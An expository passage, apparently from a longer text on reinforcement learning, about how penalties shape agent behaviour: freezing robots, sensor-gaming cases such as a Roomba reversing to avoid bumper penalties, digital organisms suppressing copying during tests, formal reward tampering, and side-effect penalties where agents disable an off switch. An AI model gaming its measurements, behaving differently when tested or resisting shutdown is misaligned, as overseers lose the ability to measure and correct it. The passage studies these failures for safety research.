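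The robot stands still because of how its planner predicts people's movements. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reports that nearly all such systems before 2010 first predicted where people would go and then planned a path around the predictions. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards the robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. If the planner reserves a space 0.6 metres wide for each person and widens each space by 0.8 metres for every second it looks ahead, the two spaces fill the corridor after 1.75 seconds. The planner finds no safe path beyond that point, so the robot stays where it is.

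Trautman and Krause argue that more accurate predictions would not solve the problem, because it has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. If people are walking 40 centimetres apart, a robot half a metre wide can't fit between them, even if it knows their intended paths perfectly. People step aside a little when someone comes towards them, but the planner predicts each person's path as if the robot were not there, so it doesn't account for the gap that would open if the robot moved forward. Trautman and Krause propose predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that a plan can rely on some cooperation.

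Extra training or a curiosity bonus would not help here, because the planner doesn't learn from rewards. But like the hand that never touches the block, a robot that never moves forward never sees anyone make room for it. A robot that models cooperation can also make the opposite mistake, by expecting people to step aside when they won't. Ten years after the 2010 paper, the default navigation method in ROS, a widely used set of robot software, was still prone to freezing.

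### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for the hot-stove effect is to give up less quickly. If the learner in the earlier gamble makes 100 contacts before it decides, the chance that its average is below zero falls from 86 per cent to about 22 per cent. Denrell and March point out that slower learning also makes a learner more likely to stay with options that really are bad. If the two outcomes of contact instead had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each contact would lose 0.4 points on average, and 100 contacts would lose 40.

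*Optimistic starting values* have a similar effect. The designer sets the initial estimates too high, so the agent keeps trying an action until experience has brought its estimate down. If the learner starts with a credit of 20 points, as though it had already made ten contacts worth 2 points each, the chance that it abandons the good gamble falls to about 32 per cent. But it then always loses 22 or 24 points on the bad gamble before it stops, instead of 2 or 4. The method suits a table, where each estimate changes only when the agent tries that action. In a neural network, one bad contact can lower the estimates for many similar actions that the agent has never tried.

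Curiosity bonuses work with neural networks, but they add a second objective. Huang and colleagues found that they also depend on a good choice of what the agent should be curious about. Their predictor also needed some training first, so on the real hand they switched on the bonus only after 8,000 of the 25,000 steps. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gave a walking robot an exploration reward and removed it after a few rounds of training so that it would not influence the final policy. This works only if the robot has found the task reward before the exploration reward is removed.

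Demonstrations address an agent's lack of skill most directly, since they show it what good contact looks like. Li and Shi added a few scripted examples of rule-abiding behaviour to their agents' training, along with a small reward for each required step. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, these agents broke rules 0.66 times per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained only on the outcome. They also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they had not become passive. Success rates were low for both, at 10 and 12 per cent. One of the two researchers works for a company that builds such agents.

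Imitation learning requires someone to produce demonstrations, and copying a person does not guarantee useful contact. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), robots learned by imitation to pull objects out of clutter. The best policy used force readings and a camera, and succeeded 80 per cent more often than one with only a camera. The other policies often ran out of time, partly because they pulled away from objects when there was no large force to avoid.

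Some recent work teaches agents to handle contact directly, rather than through the penalty. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained a robot arm to push a fragile peg into a hole. The arm could control either its position or the force it applied. Force control is risky in free space, where nothing resists the arm, so the policy learned to avoid it early in training. It was then unlikely to try force control at the hole, where it was useful. The researchers added a training signal that taught the policy to choose force control whenever the arm was in contact. In tests on a real arm with very uncertain position estimates, the resulting policy succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for policies that controlled only position. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the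 extra signal, because the position-only policies also lacked the option of force control. The signal also depends on knowing when the arm is in contact, which a simulator can report exactly.

*Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025) uses another aid that exists only in simulation. A virtual force moves objects early in training, and the robot's own movements gradually replace it.

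The commonest remedy in walking robots is to introduce the penalties gradually. For the Solo12 robot, the designers used

reward = r_speed − k × r_penalty

and raised k slowly from 0 to 1, so the robot first learned to follow the commanded speed in any manner and then refined its gait. The idea has been tested directly at least once: in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), raising the weight of a failure penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training gave clearly more early forward movement than a constant weight of 1, over ten trials.

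Designers still raise penalties gradually during training. The penalties in *GeCCo* (2025), a policy for legged robots, start at zero and grow as the robot masters harder terrain. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends steadily increasing a penalty on jerky actions, because a large penalty from the start can keep the policy from choosing rewarding actions. Other designers limit the penalty itself. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) does not penalise forces up to 10 newtons over the safety limit, so that the robot does not become too cautious.

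If the penalty increases gradually, the agent is roughest when it is least skilled. This does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot hand would hit hardest in the first hours of training. The agent may also learn a rough technique that small changes cannot make gentle. If the penalty then grows too fast, the agent may stop acting altogether, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns.

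Starting without the impact penalty also does not suit every task. It would probably have made things worse with Huang and colleagues' fragile block, because the agents trained without the penalty were the ones that learned to leave the block alone.

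## Keeping the penalty from being measured

In most of the examples so far, the agent received a penalty whenever it did the thing the designer wanted to prevent. But a real robot needs a device to detect that event, and the penalty depends on the device's reading. The designer of the delivery robot wants to prevent collisions, but a signal from a switch in the bumper triggers the penalty.

Suppose the robot has a bumper only at the front. As before, it earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 per step, and it now loses 5 each time the bumper registers a bump. The recipient is 10 steps away, along a busy corridor.

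| How the robot drives | Steps | Collisions | Recorded bumps | Score in training | Score if every collision counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, fast | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards, carefully | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Backwards | 12 | 3 | 0 | 8 | −7 |

Driving backwards causes the most collisions and gets the highest score in training. Raising the penalty for each recorded bump from 5 points to 50 lowers the score for fast driving to −90, but driving backwards still scores 8, which is still the highest score.

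The expected penalty for a trip is

b × c × q

where b is the penalty per recorded bump, c is the number of collisions and q is the share of them that the bumper registers. Halving q reduces the penalty exactly as much as halving c. If the bumper missed half of all collisions however the robot drove, the designer could simply double b. The trouble here is that q depends on what the robot does: it is 1 when the robot drives forwards and 0 when it drives backwards.

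The robot can learn to drive in reverse without knowing anything about bumpers, as long as it sometimes reverses by chance early in training. The training update doesn't use the actual number of collisions. A designer who looks only at the bump count sees it fall to zero, just as it would if the robot had learned to drive carefully.

### Sensors that miss or misreport

A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors. According to the post, it learnt to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back." *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, quotes the post.

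The system seems to have used reinforcement learning, since it had a neural network and a reward scheme. This one anecdote is the only evidence for the case. The post doesn't explain how its writer noticed the reversing, though anyone in the room could have seen it. It also gives no figures for the length of training or the number of collisions before and after.

The same list includes a case from published research in which a reinforcement learning agent, R2D3, controlled a sensor reading. The agent had to stack two blocks in a simulator so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. It learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that, because of a bug, left the sensor active after contact ended. R2D3 earned a reward from this false reading, unlike the Roomba, which avoided a penalty through a missing one.

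### False readings in evolved systems

Other well-known cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score each program in a population and copy the better ones with random changes. A program need not learn anything during its own run, but selection depends on its score just as reinforcement learning depends on the reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. In one of them, from 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks on to a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the score in effect penalised force.

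Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator, where the fault was in the calculation of the force where the hook meets the cable. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero. For example, a counter that holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 returns to 0 at 65,536. The evolved controllers applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

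A penalty that grows with force normally favours gentler braking. With the overflow, the score worsens as the force rises, then suddenly becomes perfect. A force that large would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart.

Ofria used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources, to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could also evolve to perform tasks that made their code run faster, which let them copy themselves faster. He wanted to exclude that effect, so whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

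Copying rates in the main population should then have stopped improving. They stayed constant at first but later began to rise, which is how Ofria discovered that something was wrong. He had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so the test recorded no improvement.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to improve. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, and one that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test. The test ran only after a mutation, so an organism that passed could keep its advantage afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main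 environment. The system removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

In both cases, evolution found the fault in the measurement by selecting whatever scored well. Neither case shows how often an agent trained by reinforcement learning would find a similar fault. Researchers also chose to tell these anecdotes because the results were surprising, so they don't show how common such faults are.

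In another anecdote, an evolutionary algorithm from the University of Freiburg played the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, collected the points for killing the enemy, and repeated this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* attributes this to a bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the kill earned enough points for an extra life, which would have replaced the one lost in the jump.

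### Pausing a game before losing it

Tom Murphy wrote two programs to play games on the Nintendo Entertainment System. The first uses a person's play to infer what counts as winning, by finding numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up. The second searches for button presses that make those numbers go up. It saves the state of the game, tries several dozen possible futures, commits to the next ten frames of the most promising one, and repeats. The programs search for good moves instead of learning a policy from rewards.

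The second program played *Tetris* very badly, stacking the falling pieces almost at random and never completing a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Anyone watching the recording could see this.

Unlike the braking case, pausing involved no false reading, since the game really had not been lost. But the program's measure of progress counted a paused game as still in play, even though the player could no longer achieve anything. Pausing is more like the robot that parks by its dock to avoid bumps than the robot that reverses into people.

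All of these systems benefited from an assumption the designer had not thought to check, such as that a vacuum cleaner drives forwards or that numbers do not overflow. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this makes simulator bugs relevant to real machines. The designer of a traffic system, for example, may assume that the routing software has no faults, and a capable agent could find one. They add that designers usually don't write such assumptions down, because the details never occurred to them.

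### A formal account of input tampering

Researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University set out a mathematical account of the problem in 2019 and later revised it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes changing the program that calculates the reward from changing the information that goes into it. It calls the second *RF-input tampering*, where RF stands for reward function.

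Their model has a hidden state of the world, Sₜ, and an observation of it, Oₜ:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The reward program receives only the observation. The symbol Θₜ (theta) stands for how the observation relates to the state, for example whether something is blocking the camera. Some change in this relationship is normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means changing it beyond the range the designer intended.

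The incentive follows a chain of causes:

action → Θ → observation → reward

Tampering can increase the agent's reward if its action can change Θ and the new Θ leads to an observation with a higher reward. Each arrow in the chain means only that one thing may affect the next, so the chain does not prove that tampering will increase the reward. For example, covering a camera gains nothing if the reward program treats a dark picture as a failure.

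In one example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a small grid. It gains a point for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can visit a special square that adds a fake diamond to its view. It scores highest by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the 2019 version, the agent also loses a point for each rock in view. The fake diamonds cover whatever the agent would otherwise have seen, so they can also hide rocks.

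By this definition, taping over the delivery robot's bumper would clearly be tampering, but driving backwards is a borderline case, because the bumper still works as designed and only faces away from the obstacle. Whether that goes beyond the intended range depends on whether the designer meant the robot to reverse.

An agent that blinds itself usually does worse at its task. If the robot uses the same camera to steer and to earn its reward, covering the camera makes it harder to find the recipient. Everitt and colleagues point out that this disadvantage disappears if the agent and the reward program have separate sensors. The robot loses nothing when a bumper that only counts penalties stops responding. People have also switched off devices meant to warn them of injuries they could not feel.

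### Rewards based on what the agent predicts

Everitt and colleagues develop a repair that Hibbard proposed in 2012. The agent uses a model of its environment to estimate the present state and predict future ones. An ordinary agent of this kind chooses the plan with the highest total reward for its predicted *observations*, ΣR(Oₖ), while the repaired agent uses the total reward for its predicted *states*, ΣR(Sₖ). Everitt and colleagues call these state-based rewards "model-based rewards" in the 2019 version of their paper, and discuss a closely related form as "belief-based rewards" in the later version.

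Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate model, which predicts that driving backwards down the corridor will cause three collisions and no bumper signals. If the reward depends on the signals, this plan scores 8 and the robot reverses. If the reward depends on the collisions, the plan scores −7, and the robot chooses careful driving, which scores 4. Changing what the bumper detects then doesn't help, because the predicted collisions stay the same. The robot uses observations only as information about the state, so it has reason to keep them accurate.

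Tampering with its own beliefs, for example by erasing its memory of a collision, would not help the agent either, as long as it judges each plan by its *current* beliefs about the future. It predicts that the collision will happen whether or not the robot remembers it later. An agent that judged plans by what it would believe afterwards would have a reason to deceive itself.

The repair depends on several assumptions:

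- The reward program has to find the collisions in the agent's model. This is difficult if the model is a neural network, because its numbers need not have any obvious meaning, and the meaning can shift as training continues. For example, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later one as (0.1, 0.9).
- The observations must sometimes reveal what matters. A model that learns to predict sensor readings has no reason to represent rear collisions if no reading ever depends on them. A robot with only a front bumper and no other way to detect a collision therefore cannot be repaired by better mathematics alone.
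- The agent can affect the world only through its actions. The proof does not cover an agent whose model or reward program leaks into its surroundings in some other way.

The repair also does not correct a reward that is wrong to begin with. If the designer forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, even a perfect model of fire exits will not add that penalty. Everitt and colleagues do not test the method in experiments, and describe practical algorithms and tests as the next step.

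An agent can also exploit errors in a learned model. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a learned model of a video game. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball. In the 2019 version of their work, Everitt and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their result, which treats the model and the part that chooses actions as a single agent. In the fireball case, the model was the environment for the part that chose actions, so that part could exploit the model's errors. They expect this failure to be less dangerous than others, because a policy that relies on such errors usually works badly in the real environment.

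### Practical repairs

The simplest fix for the delivery robot is to add another sensor. Hackaday's *Problem and Setup* describes a home-built robot that used reinforcement learning to drive without hitting obstacles, and detected collisions with an accelerometer. An accelerometer measures changes in motion, so it can register a jolt from behind as well as from the front, though it might miss a slow push. This robot drove at a small fixed speed, so it could not learn to keep a collision from being detected by slowing down.

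A designer can fit a robot with a bumper and an accelerometer and apply the penalty if either detects a collision. If each independently misses 10 per cent of collisions, both will miss only 1 per cent. But that figure is for the driving the designer tested, and training changes how the robot drives. If both sensors miss collisions in which the robot backs slowly into something, a robot that learns to reverse slowly may have only collisions that neither detects. The sensors therefore need different weaknesses, and the designer has to test them again on the trained robot.

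Extra sensors also cause false alarms. If the accelerometer mistakes two door sills for collisions on every trip, the score for careful driving falls from 4 to −6. The robot then has a reason to avoid doorways, and an untrained robot may learn to stay at its dock.

Designers can also calculate the penalty from an estimate of the whole situation. In a simulator, the program can check directly whether the robot's body overlaps with a person or a wall. In a real building, it can compare the robot's commands with its movement. If the wheels are turning but the robot has stopped, it has probably hit something, whichever way it was facing. This is a simple form of the state-based reward described above, except that the designer writes the model, so the robot's training does not alter it.

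Such an estimate can be wrong too, as the overflow in Feldt's simulator shows, but basic physics can expose some errors. The average force needed to stop an aircraft is mv²/2d, where m is its mass, v its speed and d the stopping distance. A 20-tonne aircraft that lands at 60 metres per second and stops in 100 metres needs an average force of 360,000 newtons. If the simulator gives a force near zero for that stop, the reading must be false, and the program can reject the run or give it the maximum penalty.

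The designer should also check the result against a measure not used in training. For the delivery robot, a person could watch some trips and count the collisions. Ofria happened to have such a check, because he could compare the rates in the main population with what the test should have allowed. Feldt's only warning was a score that seemed too good, and such a warning is easy to miss when the improvement is modest.

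If the robot hits three people on every trip, watching one trip is enough to discover the problem. But if only one trip in 100 includes an unrecorded collision, watching 100 trips gives about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and watching 300 raises that chance to about 95 per cent.

A check loses some of its value once it becomes part of the reward. If the designer installs a corridor camera and penalises every collision it detects, the robot may do better at first, but training also favours collisions where the camera cannot see them. The designer then needs another way to count collisions, such as inspecting the robot for dents.

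## Penalties for changing the surroundings

Better sensors help only with harms that the designer has thought to penalise. On its way down the corridor, the delivery robot could also knock over a vase, leave a fire door open or push a trolley into a corner where nobody can get it out. The designer could write a separate penalty for each of these, but would always miss others. Researchers call harms that the reward leaves out *side effects*.

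Some researchers have tried a single penalty for any change to the surroundings. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, they hope designers will then only have to specify what an agent should do, and not everything it shouldn't.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose a delivery robot loses 5 points for every irreversible change. Knocking over the vase would save it 2 steps, worth 2 points, so it goes round. But if the only way to the recipient is through a sealed door, the robot breaks the seal and takes the 5-point penalty because the delivery earns 20, whereas a ban would have prevented the delivery.

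### Baseline and deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. The *baseline* is the state of the world with which the program compares the present one, and the *deviation measure* is a formula for how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has just reached, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is the penalty weight.

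The simplest baseline is the state at the start of the episode. It works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. In a small grid world called *Sushi*, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it arrives. Eating the dish can't be undone, so an agent penalised for departing from the starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

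The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. If a customer would have eaten a plate of sushi in that world too, the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline also penalises the agent's useful work for as long as the results last. An agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it breaks as it would have without the agent. This is called *offsetting*.

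To prevent offsetting, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* in *Conservative Agency*, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent incurs the penalty for a change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

The stepwise baseline needs an addition to catch delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so comparing the two present states misses the later damage. The program therefore compares two simulated futures, one following the agent's action and one following inaction. In both, the agent does nothing from then on.

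For the deviation, an obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x of the world. In a world without chance, the reachability R(s; x) is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from s to x. If the agent can't get from s to x, R(s; x) is 0. The penalty is the average of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, with states that have become easier to reach counted as zero.

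With two vases, there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If γ is 1, breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4. The penalty is higher for two vases than for one, but each additional vase adds less. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the first adds 1/2 and the tenth adds less than 1/1,000, which gives an agent that has already broken nine very little reason to spare the tenth.

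### The vase on the conveyor belt

A simplified version of the vase world is small enough to work through by hand. The vase can be on the belt, on the floor or broken. A vase on the belt breaks at the next step unless the agent takes it off. The agent earns 50 points the first time it takes the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The reachabilities below use a γ of 0.99.

| From | To belt | To floor | To broken |
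|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Floor | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent rescues the vase at the first step by moving it from the belt to the floor. If the agent had never acted, the vase would now be broken. The broken state is the only one that is harder to reach when the vase is on the floor than when it is already broken, because the agent would need two steps to break it. The penalty is (1 − 0.99²)/3, or about 0.0066, at every step until the end. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the penalty stops once the vase breaks.

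The next table gives the total penalty for both courses of action, before the program multiplies it by β.

| After the rescue, the agent | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the floor | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Puts it back on the belt | 11.9 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores 0.12 better by breaking the vase. It has already collected the 50 points, so this small difference alone determines its choice. Under the stepwise baseline, putting the vase back counts as a new change with a bad predicted outcome, so the agent leaves the vase where it is.

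The agent's incentive to break the vase also depends on how deviation is measured. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state. Its penalty under the inaction baseline is then zero, so it has no reason to break anything. But if the measure also counts states that have become *easier* to reach, the intact vase incurs a penalty of 2/3 per step, and breaking it reduces the total by 12.

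### Results in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations with a Q-learning agent in *Sushi*, *Vase* and a third world, *Box*, from the puzzles of Leike and colleagues. In *Box*, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, while a slightly longer route keeps it movable. The researchers scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, and averaged them over 20 runs. The table lists the worlds in which each combination failed.

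| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline (γ = 0.99) | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Relative reachability (γ = 0.99) | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability (γ = 1) | Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability (γ = 1), counting increases too | Sushi | Vase | none |

The failures generally scored 0 and the successes close to 1. With the first measure, the agent avoids interference in *Sushi* only because it can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and is the same for every action.

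An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in *Sushi* and 0.98 in *Vase*, so those two worlds mainly show the trouble a badly designed penalty can cause. A penalty fixed a serious problem only in *Box*, where the unpenalised agent scored 0.

The test conditions also favoured the penalties. The program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance measure. A designer with a real robot has no such measure for choosing β.

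### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the agent learns how well it could do at a set of auxiliary goals that it is not actually pursuing. The penalty is the amount by which an action changes those prospects compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

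Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could expect on goal i after action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent receives its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where λ is the penalty weight.

The reasoning is that breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint affects every goal that needs a clean floor. If the designer has written the wrong reward, the right one is probably among the goals such damage would affect. An agent that stays able to achieve many goals will therefore tend to stay able to achieve the right one, even if it isn't one of the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues chose these goals at random, and five were enough in the grid world they examined most closely.

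Because the formula uses an absolute value, the agent also incurs a penalty for *improving* its prospects. For example, a robot that somebody is about to switch off could improve its prospects at nearly every goal by disabling the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The full method got the best outcome in all five grid worlds. Changing one part of the method at a time produced the expected failures. With the starting state as baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to somebody. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled the off switch. The original form of relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed both the vase and the off-switch tests.

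These agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. An agent that learned without a model passed four of the tests but disabled the off switch. It had two steps to do this before the shutdown. The penalty compared acting with waiting only one step ahead, and it found little difference because the agent could wait at the first step and still disable the switch at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would have given a penalty of 250.

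The method also penalises ending an episode. The agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal once the episode is over, so its prospects all fall to zero and the penalty is 1. This discourages early exits like the one the robot on the stairs found. But in most of these grid worlds, reaching the goal also ends the episode. The task reward for reaching it is 1, so success is worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

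### A richer test world

In a grid world with a single vase, an agent can cause only one or two side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for removing red cells or for building patterns in marked squares. Fragile green patterns lie in its way but don't affect its reward. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

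Wainwright and Eckersley penalised the agent a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. They measured the actual damage separately, by comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent. The table shows averages over 100 levels of the removal task, as shares of the maximum.

| Level and penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
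|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners, 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners, 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Spawners, 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners, 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage by almost a third and reduced performance only slightly. With spawners, it did more harm than good. The yellow patterns are random and never match exactly, so they score about 0.1 even when the agent leaves them alone. The moderate penalty raised that score to 0.91, because the agents destroyed yellow cells to return the grid to its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. The highest penalty prevented the damage, but only because the agents did almost nothing.

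A third task only required the agent to reach an exit. Without a penalty, agents found it 64 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.1 per cell cut this to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage to green patterns.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The researchers used only one auxiliary goal because learning many would have been too slow. They let an agent move at random, trained a network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary goal, although it has no obvious connection with green cells.

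On the building task with spawners, the agent earned 11 per cent more reward than an agent without a penalty and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing on this task. Results were more mixed on three tasks without spawners. Compared with the unpenalised agent, side effects fell by 72 per cent on the easiest building task, but by only 37 per cent on a more crowded one, where the agent also earned less. On the removal task they fell by only a quarter, and the starting-state penalty did much better.

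Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal works. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns makes an agent worse at most goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. This doesn't follow from their explanation, and they could not account for it. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

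### Recent work and practical use

Work on these penalties continues, but there is no clear sign that anyone relies on one outside test environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, penalising only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each proposed action and a cautious default such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the total difference between the scores. The tests used a modified set of programming problems and a collection of text games.

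Developers of agents that operate software also worry about irreversible actions, but some address them with rules about tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) treats side-effect penalties as an earlier approach to the same concern, and mentions work that labels each tool with its capabilities and enforces restrictions on its use. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) is about classifying agents' actions by how reversible they are. Such a scheme needs no baseline, but someone has to classify the actions.

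### Why no baseline is neutral

A general penalty is attractive because it is meant to spare the designer from deciding which changes matter. The main objection is that the designer still decides this by choosing the baseline and deviation measure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several cases.

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but a self-driving car on a motorway will crash whenever it stops steering, so its stepwise baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already pointed out that such a car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

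An agent should sometimes undo the effects of its own actions. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door doesn't cancel that penalty. If the measure counts improvements as well as losses, shutting the door adds a second penalty. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to shut the door, but it also gives the agent that rescued the vase from the belt a reason to put it back.

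The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases 1 kilogram of poison and another releases 10 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the process that releases poison scores better. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because this remains true until the weight is high enough that the plant shuts down.

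When small causes have large effects, almost anything the agent does makes the future differ from the baseline, including the weather. A better model of the world makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. The penalty is then either so strong that the agent does nothing or too weak to prevent real damage.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default, which need not be safe or sensible. The baseline is used to filter out events the agent didn't cause, such as the customer eating the sushi. This answers the objection that inaction can be dangerous, but it doesn't identify the default for a car that is already moving. The paper assumes the baseline is given and leaves the choice of baseline to future work.

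A proposed solution to the problem with the two vases is to use the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. An agent that earns points for every moment the rescued vase is intact won't put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that the agent would have a new reason to resist being switched off.

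Designers can also abandon neutrality and build in some values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to use the equipment, and keeping those skills as its auxiliary goals. The robot would then incur a penalty for any action that interfered with them. This is less work than listing every harm, but a harm unrelated to any of those goals could again go unpenalised.

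Lindner and colleagues also propose asking the designer for feedback when the deviation from the baseline is large, instead of only subtracting points. The baseline would then determine only when to ask, and a person would judge whether the change mattered. With a poor baseline, the agent would still interrupt people over harmless changes or fail to ask about the coffee in the car.

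## Setting the size and form of the penalty

Increasing a penalty's weight often has no effect on a robot's behaviour over a wide range, until a small further increase changes the behaviour completely. A designer might instead expect a slightly larger penalty to make the robot slightly more careful.

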